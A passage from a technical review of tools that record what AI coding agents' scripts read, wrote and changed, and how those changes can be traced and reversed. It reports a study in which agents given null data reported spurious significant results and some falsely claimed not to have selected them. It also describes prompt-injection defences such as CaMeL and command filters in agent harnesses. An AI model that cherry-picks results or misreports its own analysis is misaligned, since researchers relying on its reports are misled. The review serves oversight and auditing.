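2. When a marked process closes a file, code in the kernel saves a reference to the file and lets the process continue.
3. A separate thread looks up the file's size and modification time and calculates a checksum from its contents.
4. shournal stores this information in a database together with the command.

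With shournal, a user can look up which command created a file or which commands have used it. shournal can also archive the scripts that a command read, so its database can contain a version of a script that the agent has since overwritten.

Kirchner and colleagues tested shournal on work that uses many files: copying the Linux source code, checking it out with Git, and compiling a program. The copying test read and wrote more than 120,000 files within a few seconds. shournal's kernel module added less than 0.5 percent to the median running time in every test. A second version, for computers whose administrators don't want to install a kernel module, added less than 6.3 percent. In some of these tests, SPADE more than doubled the running time. Each file event took up 174 bytes, so one gigabyte holds about six million.

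The overhead is low partly because shournal records little. It tracks only when files are closed and when processes start and end, so if a script deletes `orders.csv` without opening it, shournal misses the deletion. By default, the checksum covers only three 256-byte pieces of a large file. If an agent changes one amount in the middle of a large table from 80 to 90, the size stays the same and the checksum probably does too. Shournal also has the n-by-m problem because it treats a command as one unit. For `python summary.py`, it would connect both output files to both inputs.

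Using shournal with an agent takes some setup. A person turns it on by adding two lines to a settings file such as `.bashrc`, which the shell normally reads only at the start of an interactive session. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* describes one setup that runs each command in a new, non-interactive shell with `/bin/sh -c`. That shell wouldn't read the file, so the developers would have to start shournal another way. If the agent works inside a Docker container, they would also need shournal's separate Docker edition.

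### Many short-lived scripts

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) describe how an agent usually inspects the data, runs preliminary analyses, revises them, and reports one result. If the agent saves each version as `analysis.py`, only the last one remains.

noWorkflow suits this habit. Each run becomes a separate trial with its own copy of the code, so five versions under one file name give five trials. The tool doesn't need the agent to commit anything to a version-control system. UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *noWorkflow as an experiment management tool* (2023) lists this among its advantages, along with minimal setup and the ability to cope with almost nonexistent workflows, which is a fair description of an agent's scratch folder. Because noWorkflow stores identical files only once, fifty trials that read the same 50 MB table add one copy of it, not fifty.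 rdtLite needs more care. It saves its record in a folder named after the script, and the user has to make sure that a new run doesn't overwrite the previous record.

The script versions an agent discards can matter as much as the final one. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. At the usual threshold, a single analysis chosen in advance would find a "significant" effect about 5 percent of the time. The agents reported one 54 to 98 percent of the time, because they could look at the results before choosing what to report. Some claimed not to have selected results when they had. A record of every analysis the agent ran would let a reader check such a claim.

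A record of the trials would not be enough to correct the result, though. Some agents adjusted their results for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to try. Gunsilius and colleagues instead propose resetting the agent and rerunning it on parts of the data to measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks good. This method needs the code of the final analysis but no record of the search.

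Agents sometimes run short-lived code without saving it to a file, for example by passing it to Python in the command with `python -c`. The `now run` command takes a script file, so the software would have to save such code to a file first.

### Recording by default

An agent sends its commands to other software, which can run them with a recorder on, whereas a scientist has to install a recorder and remember to use it.

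Some of this software already checks commands before running them. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the shell tool rejects commands such as `rm -rf`, `sudo` and `git push` by default. It presumably would not stop a Python script from deleting files, since the command it checks is only `python summary.py`.

The software that runs an agent's code can even dictate which language the agent writes in. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a server that accepts code only in a safe subset of Scala. The compiler checks each piece of code before it runs and rejects any that could, for example, leak classified data. Any agent that supports a common protocol for tools can use the server without changes. In tests with three models on customer-service tasks, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of the code snippets needed at least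 one retry because they didn't compile. Replacing plain Python with recorded Python is a much smaller change for the agent, which can keep writing the same code.

For `summary.py`, the exchange could work like this:

1. The agent asks to run `python summary.py`, and the software gives the tool call an identifier, say `call_17`.
2. The software runs `now run summary.py` instead.
3. noWorkflow records the run and gives the trial an identifier.
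4. The software stores the trial's identifier next to `call_17` in the agent's log and returns `wrote 2 files` to the agent as usual.

A reader of the log could then go straight from the tool call to the values and files in the trial. For R, the software could replace `Rscript summary.R` with a command that calls `prov.run("summary.R")` and store the record's location in the same way.

This is only a design, and real commands are messier. An agent may write `cd data && python clean.py | head`, or run `make`, which starts Python itself. The developers could handle many of these cases by placing a small program named `python` where the shell looks first and having it call `now run`. They would also have to install noWorkflow alongside the project's packages, under a Python version that works for both.

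If a script fails only because the recorder can't handle some piece of syntax, the agent may waste time trying to fix correct code. The software could run the script again without the recorder, but the first attempt may already have changed files or sent a message, and the second would repeat those actions. It would be safer to test whether the recorder can process the script before running any of it.

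RDataTracker and noWorkflow run in the same process as the script, so their records are weaker evidence of what the script did than records kept by a separate program it can't control.

### K-Dense BYOK

K-Dense BYOK keeps its record outside the script. It is a free research assistant from the company K-Dense that runs on the researcher's own computer. Its agent, Kady, works in an ordinary folder. For every tool call, the application adds one line to a log with the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written. It also fingerprints each file with a SHA-256 hash of its contents. Kady has no tool for writing to this log.

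When Kady uses a tool for reading or editing a file, the application knows which file it is. Brueckner and colleagues call shell commands "opaque", because the text of a command doesn't reveal everything it does. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after each command. It labels each link between a step and a file:

- "Observed" means that a tool named the file, or that a comparison found the change and no neighboring step could have caused it.
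- "Inferred" means that a neighboring step might have caused the change.
- "Declared" means that only the model says there is a link.

If two commands finish before the first comparison runs, the application can't determine which of them changed a file, so it marks the links as inferred.

The fingerprints also help when results change. Suppose Kady describes a figure in its notebook, then fixes a bug and redraws the figure. The text may now describe a figure that no longer exists, so the application marks the reference as out of date.

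A folder comparison detects changes by file size or modification time, so it misses a rewrite that leaves both the same. It can also miss a command that finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete. By itself, it can't show which files a script only read, because reading doesn't change their contents. The application compares up to 20,000 files at each step and fingerprints files of up to 512 MB. When it reaches a limit, it marks the step as incomplete.

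Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that "what a command did internally remains unknown". They consider it more urgent to record the versions of Python and its libraries, and the random seeds, which the log also omits. noWorkflow records the modules a script loads, and Lerner and colleagues explain that rdtLite records the environment along with the execution. A script recorder could therefore supply both the internal steps and much of the missing information about the environment.

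K-Dense BYOK scored higher than two commercial platforms in a comparison on 20 research tasks, especially on whether someone else could rerun the work. Its developers designed and ran the comparison. They scored only the files that each agent delivered, so the results are little evidence about the log itself.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) connects an agent's decisions with the computations around them. It extends the W3C's PROV model with types for AI agents, tools, prompts and model responses, and builds the recording into Flowcept, an existing provenance system.

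Flowcept's `@flowcept_task` is a Python decorator, a line placed above a function to change how it behaves. It records the function's inputs and outputs each time the function runs. A second decorator does the same for an agent's tools and links each use to the agent. If a tool calls a language model, a wrapper around the model records the prompt, the response and the model's settings.

The example for PROV-AGENT is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings, and an agent chooses one for the next layer, so an error in layer 2 could affect every layer above it. With PROV-AGENT, someone who notices a strange choice can trace it back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, or forward to the later layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers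 ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. They report no overhead figures.

This approach suits a fixed workflow in which the programmer knows the important functions in advance. A new script from an agent has no decorators unless the agent adds them. The developers could tell the agent to add them, but then the record would again depend on the script's author. `summary.py` has no functions, so the agent would have nothing to decorate.

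### A laboratory notebook that links each number to its source

Penkov and Shen started from the result. They work with APS ELN, an electronic notebook in which a materials laboratory stores samples, measurement files and numbers. Agents made 26 percent of its 7,710 entries and changes between March and October 2026.

In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) first checked the origin of 26 numbers that people had typed in across six studies. The notebook's file-reading software could reproduce 13 of them from the attached files, but it got a different value for four and had no matching value for nine. In two studies recorded by agents, the agents carefully named the source files in their written descriptions but didn't enter any measured results in the table for numbers, so other software couldn't easily check or search the results.

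In the new version, every number has one of four kinds of source:

| Source | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reader | The notebook's software extracted the number from a file |
| Derived | The server calculated it from other stored numbers |
| Manual | A person typed it |
| Unknown | Nobody supplied a source |

For a Reader value, the notebook stores the file, the name and version of the reading software, and the name of the extracted quantity. For a Derived value, an agent can't simply submit its own answer. It chooses a formula that the server already knows, and the server does the calculation. One such formula gives the rate at which a coating wears away when something slides back and forth on it:

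*K* = *A* / (2*FN*)

*A* is the average cross-sectional area of the worn track, *F* is the load and *N* is the number of cycles. In the example, three measurements of the area average 5.98 × 10⁻³ mm², the load is 9.81 newtons and there are 1,000 cycles, so *K* is about 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimeter. The notebook saves the inputs and the version of the formula used.

An automatic check can later re-extract or recalculate every number and report any changes. Agents used the new version to record two studies with 46 numbers in total, and the check found no changes. A separate program that didn't use the notebook's file readers closely reproduced 44 of the numbers and got within about 10 percent of the other two.

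These checks are stronger than those a script recorder normally provides, because the notebook tests whether the source still gives the same number. But they cover only calculations that someone has prepared in advance. If an agent calculated the wear rate in its own Python script and submitted the answer without a source, the notebook would mark the answer as unknown. Penkov and Shen also tested the design on only two short studies, and Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook.

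### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, tracks every value while an agent's code runs. It does this to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL separates the work. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. In a slightly shortened version of their example, the agent has to find Bob's email address and send a message:

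```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}")
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's developers describe these labels as "tags assigned to each individual value". Here the tag on `email` shows that it came from the channel's messages, which anyone in the channel could have written. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and can refuse to send it.

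noWorkflow 2 would record a similar link between `messages` and `email`, but a reader would normally look at it after the run. CaMeL uses the link during the run to decide whether an action may go ahead.

CaMeL can track values so thoroughly because it controls what the code may contain. Plans can't include arbitrary `while` loops or, according to Odersky and colleagues, define their own functions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) still consider the language too permissive for strong guarantees and suggest replacing it with a smaller one. The restrictions are already severe for data analysis, since even a Python version of `total_paid` from the earlier R example would not be allowed. A value also loses its tag if it leaves the interpreter and enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

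The restrictions do allow some checks before a plan runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, reads the plan's abstract syntax tree and gives each variable one of four levels:

trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

The last level is for answers from the model that reads untrusted text. A value computed from several others gets the highest level among them. In the example, the text "Meeting at 3pm" is trusted, `messages` is untrusted and `email` has the level qllm. CaMeLoT can therefore reject the plan before any tool runs if a policy requires a trusted recipient. It deliberately handles loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans.

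### The same script in each system

The table shows what each system would probably record if an agent ran `summary.py`, which adds up the paid orders to get 240.0 and separately counts the staff. It assumes that PROV-AGENT's decorator is on the tool that runs commands, and that the agent enters 240.0 in the laboratory notebook by itself.

| System | Record of the run | Recorded source of 240.0 |
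|---|---|---|
| noWorkflow 2 | The values, statements and files | `orders.csv`, through `paid` and `total` |
| shournal | The command and the four data files | Both input files |
| K-Dense BYOK | The command and the two changed files | The command |
| PROV-AGENT | The command and the text `wrote 2 files` | None |
| APS ELN | Only the number | Unknown |
| CaMeL | Each value and its origin, after a rewrite | The tool call that read the orders |

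CaMeL would probably need the rewrite because its plans use tools for outside actions, whereas `summary.py` opens files itself. Of the six, only noWorkflow 2 could separate the orders from the staff list while running the script as the agent wrote it.

If the agent had misspelled "paid" as "Paid", shournal and K-Dense BYOK could identify the exact version of `total.txt` that the command wrote, but only the noWorkflow trial would show why the file contained 0.

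## Can the record help reverse what a script changed?

If an agent's script changes a file it should have left alone, someone has to find out what it changed, find every result that later steps computed from the change, and restore the old state. Derivations help find the affected results, but they don't contain the old file, so the recorder must have saved a copy before the change to make restoring it possible.

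In this constructed example, a shop keeps its tax rate, 0.2, in `config.json`. The agent's script wrongly changes it to 0.25 and writes two reports:

```python
import json                             # line 1
config = {"tax_rate": 0.25}             # line 2
with open("config.json", "w") as f:     # line 3
    json.dump(config, f)                # line 4
with open("sales.txt") as f:            # line 5
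    sales = float(f.read())             # line 6
tax = sales * config["tax_rate"]        # line 7
with open("tax.txt", "w") as f:         # line 8
    f.write(str(tax))                   # line 9
with open("after_tax.txt", "w") as f:   # line 10
    f.write(str(sales - tax))           # line 11
```

`sales.txt` contains 240, so the reports contain 60.0 and 180.0. With the right rate, they would contain 48.0 and 192.0. Neither report existed before the run.

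### Finding the changed file and the wrong reports

Each time a script opens a file, noWorkflow records a hash of the file's contents before the access and another afterwards. The table shows the contents those hashes were computed from.

| Line | File | Opened for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `config.json` | Writing | Rate of 0.2 | Rate of 0.25 |
| 5 | `sales.txt` | Reading | 240 | 240 |
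| 8 | `tax.txt` | Writing | No file | 60.0 |
| 10 | `after_tax.txt` | Writing | No file | 180.0 |

Comparing the last two columns is enough to find the three files that the script created or changed, but it doesn't show that the new tax rate made the reports wrong.

The reports derive from the variable `config`, which the script also writes to `config.json`, but the script never reads that file. A search for later uses of `config.json` would therefore find nothing, and an operating-system graph would link the reports to `sales.txt` but not to `config.json`. With noWorkflow 2's record, a reader can trace `config.json` back to `config` on line 2, and from there forward to `tax` and both reports.

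If the script had read the rate back from the file, noWorkflow's `access_influence` rule could help. In an example from Murta and colleagues, the rule traces a rainfall chart back to two data files. A Prolog query can usually leave either file name unspecified, so the rule should also be able to trace forward from a changed file to the results it may have influenced.

That query covers only one trial. Another script might read `config.json` the next day and write an invoice. Trials recorded in the same folder share a database, so a reader can search it for every trial that opened a file with the new contents:

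```sql
SELECT trial_id, name
FROM file_access
WHERE content_hash_before = 'hash of the new config.json';
```

This also finds copies of the file under other names. It doesn't find anything that ran without noWorkflow.

### What `now restore` puts back

Pimentel added the `now restore` command so that scientists could rerun an old trial under similar conditions. This requires returning the files to their state before the trial, which someone undoing a script's changes also needs to do.

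According to the current documentation by Murta and colleagues, the command by default restores the script, the local modules it imported, and each file as it was when the trial first accessed it. The options `-s`, `-l` and `-a` leave out the script, the modules and the other files respectively. In the tax example, the first access to `config.json` overwrites it, so the copy from just before that access should bring back the rate of 0.2.

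The command can also delete files. In an example from Pimentel, restoring the first trial removes four files that did not exist before that trial. Likewise, restoring the tax trial should remove both reports. The command doesn't change files that the trial never accessed. It also doesn't change external libraries, because that could break the Python installation.

Restoring a whole trial can undo too much. Suppose someone has since corrected `sales.txt` from 240 to 250. The command would change it back to 240 along with the tax rate. To avoid this, the user can restore just one file:

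```
now restore TRIAL -f config.json -i HASH -t config_old.json
```

`-f` names the file, and `-t` gives a path for the restored copy, so the user can inspect it before replacing anything. `-i` selects a version by access time, by hash or by its position in the list of accesses. The hash is the clearest choice here, because the file's contents differ before and after the access on line 3. This form of the command can also restore files that the trial produced, including intermediate versions. In Pimentel's example, one trial wrote a file four times, and noWorkflow kept all four versions.

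The user also has to choose the right trial. If the agent ran the tax script three times, only the first trial has a copy with the rate of 0.2, because the file already contained 0.25 before the later runs.

### The backup trial

A restore could overwrite changes the user has made since the last run, so noWorkflow first checks whether any files differ from their last recorded versions. If any do, it saves the current contents as a special backup trial.

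In an example from Murta and colleagues, a user has just started adding 2015 data to the rainfall script when a collaborator asks for a change to the first version. The user runs `now restore 1`. noWorkflow saves the modified script, including the unfinished work, as trial 3 and then restores the files from trial 1. The user makes the requested change and runs the script again as trial 4, which noWorkflow records as based on trial 1.

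The backup may not cover every file that a restore can affect. In Pimentel's example, it contains the nine files that the latest trial used, but not `atlas-x.gif`, which only the first trial wrote. Restoring the first trial would remove that file. If the user had edited it by hand in the meantime, the backup might not include the edit. Copying the whole folder before restoring an old trial is therefore safer.

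### RDataTracker's copies

When RDataTracker copies an input or output file, it also records the file's original location, a timestamp and an MD5 hash. *Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R* notes that the copies survive if someone later edits or deletes the originals. The paper describes no restore command, so a user would have to copy a file back by hand.

The timing of the copies matters more. In an R version of the tax script, RDataTracker would copy `config.json` only after the script had overwritten it, so the copy would contain the new rate, 0.25, and the old rate, 0.2, would be lost. If an earlier statement had read the file, the tool would also have a copy with the old rate.

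The 2018 version could lose a file's old contents even when the script read the file. If one statement reads a table, changes it and writes it back under the same name, the tool copies the file only after the statement has finished. The copy labeled as the input would then contain the new contents.

### Changes that leave no copy

The next table shows whether each recorder would have the old `config.json` if the script had changed it differently, assuming no earlier run had saved a copy.

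| What the script does | noWorkflow | RDataTracker |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the file without reading it | Yes | No |
| Reads the file, then overwrites it in a later statement | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the file, then deletes it | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the file without opening it | No | No |
| Writes a new file and renames it over the old one | No | No |
| Calls another program that edits the file | No | No |

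The record can therefore help restore a deleted file if the script opened it first. The script in the earlier operating-system comparison read `orders.csv` before deleting it, so noWorkflow would have the contents. But if a script deletes a folder of files it never opened, the record has no copies to restore them from.

Renaming is a problem because careful programmers and many text editors often save a file by writing the new version to a temporary file, then renaming it over the original, so that a crash halfway through doesn't leave a damaged file. In Python, the renaming is usually done with `os.replace`. noWorkflow would save the temporary file but not the original, because the script never opens the original.

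noWorkflow's copies contain only the contents of files. Its table of file accesses has no columns for a file's owner or permissions, so the record can't be used to reverse a change to who may read `config.json`. The copies are also normally in the same folder as the script, so a command that deletes the whole folder deletes them too. A second copy kept somewhere the agent can't write would still be available for recovery.

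The recorded function call may not be enough to reverse a change to a database or remote service. If the script ran `UPDATE settings SET tax_rate = 0.25`, the record could contain that command, but the command doesn't include the old rate. Restoring the old rate would take a database backup or a log of earlier values.

The return value of a call is sometimes more useful. If the script placed an order with a supplier, the reply might contain the order number needed to cancel it. Canceling is a new action, though, and the supplier may refuse. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone by restoring a file.

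### Files that have changed again since

Restoring a saved copy of a file, even a correct one, can erase changes made since it was saved. Suppose the agent's script changed the tax rate in `config.json` on Monday, and a colleague added a delivery charge to the same file on Tuesday. Restoring the copy saved before the script ran would correct the tax rate but remove the delivery charge.

The recorded hashes can reveal this problem. Before restoring the file, a person or a program can hash the current version and compare it with the hash from just after the script's write. If they match, the file still has the contents the script gave it, and replacing it loses no later edits. If they differ, something has changed the file since. The user can then restore the old version under another name, compare it with the current one, and change only the tax rate.

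Correcting the file doesn't correct the reports. Someone has to run the calculation again with the right rate, then redo any later results that used the reports. Running the original script again would set the rate back to 0.25, so the script needs correcting first.

### Restoring variables in a notebook

Notebook tools can also go back to an earlier state, but they mainly restore the variables in memory. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (Azaz, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents NBRewind, a tool for notebooks that send some of their work to other computers. It saves a checkpoint after each cell.

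To save space, NBRewind includes only variables that the cell may have changed. It works out which ones in two steps:

1. It parses the cell's code to find the variables that the cell mentions.
2. It looks up which other variables refer to the same objects in memory and includes those too.

In one example, `df` and `raw_df` are two names for the same table. Only `raw_df` appears in a later cell, but NBRewind also saves `df`. NBRewind combines the saved checkpoints to return to an earlier cell.

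NBRewind can't save everything this way. One variable in the example is a live connection to a group of computers, and a saved copy would not be connected to anything. NBRewind instead keeps the line of code that opened the connection and runs it again. This is fine for a connection, but if the same code also sent a message, rerunning it would presumably send the message again.

Azaz and colleagues tested NBRewind on five scientific notebooks:

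| Notebook | Added time while recording | Size of checkpoints | Normal run | Unchanged rerun with NBRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 25% | 264 KB | 118 s | 16 s |
| Word count | 1% | 332 KB | 39 s | 3 s |
| Image filtering | 7% | 108 MB | 416 s | 9 s |
| Document search | 16% | 81 MB | 140 s | 12 s |
| Climate trends | 42% | 1.9 MB | 139 s | 11 s |

The added time averages 18 percent, including the time spent saving the results of work on other computers. Those results took up to another 159 MB. The reruns are fast because NBRewind reuses saved results, so they don't show how long restoring the variables alone takes. The input data was also small, at most 27 MB per notebook.

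de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *Plainbook*, describe a notebook for people who don't read code. The user describes each step in ordinary language, and an AI model writes the Python. Plainbook saves the variables after every cell and always runs a cell from the state that the previous cell left. Running a cell twice therefore has the same effect on the variables as running it once. In the earlier air-quality example, rerunning the calibration cell would multiply the original readings, not the already adjusted ones.

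Plainbook doesn't store these states in the notebook file, so the user has to run the cells again after reopening it. De Alfaro and colleagues used Plainbook for a university committee's data analysis, but they don't report how much time or memory the saved states take.

De Alfaro and colleagues use a database example to show what their method can't reverse. A cell adds a biology student to a database, and the user runs the cell twice. Plainbook restores the variables before the second run but doesn't remove the first student, so the database now has two. The researchers suggest using database transactions and logs in the future. A transaction groups changes so that a program can cancel them together before they become final.

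The same gap affects files. If a notebook cell had overwritten `config.json`, either tool could return the variable `config` to its earlier value, but the file would still contain 0.25. NBRewind packages a notebook's input files so that the notebook can run on another computer, but its rollback doesn't restore old versions in the user's folder.

Restoring only the file can cause the opposite problem, because saved notebook states may still contain values from the wrong version. Plainbook has a button that clears all saved states, so the next run reads the file again. NBRewind returns a cell's stored output if the cell's code hasn't changed, and its developers assume that input files don't change between runs. NBRewind could therefore still return a report based on the rate of 0.25 after someone corrected `config.json`.
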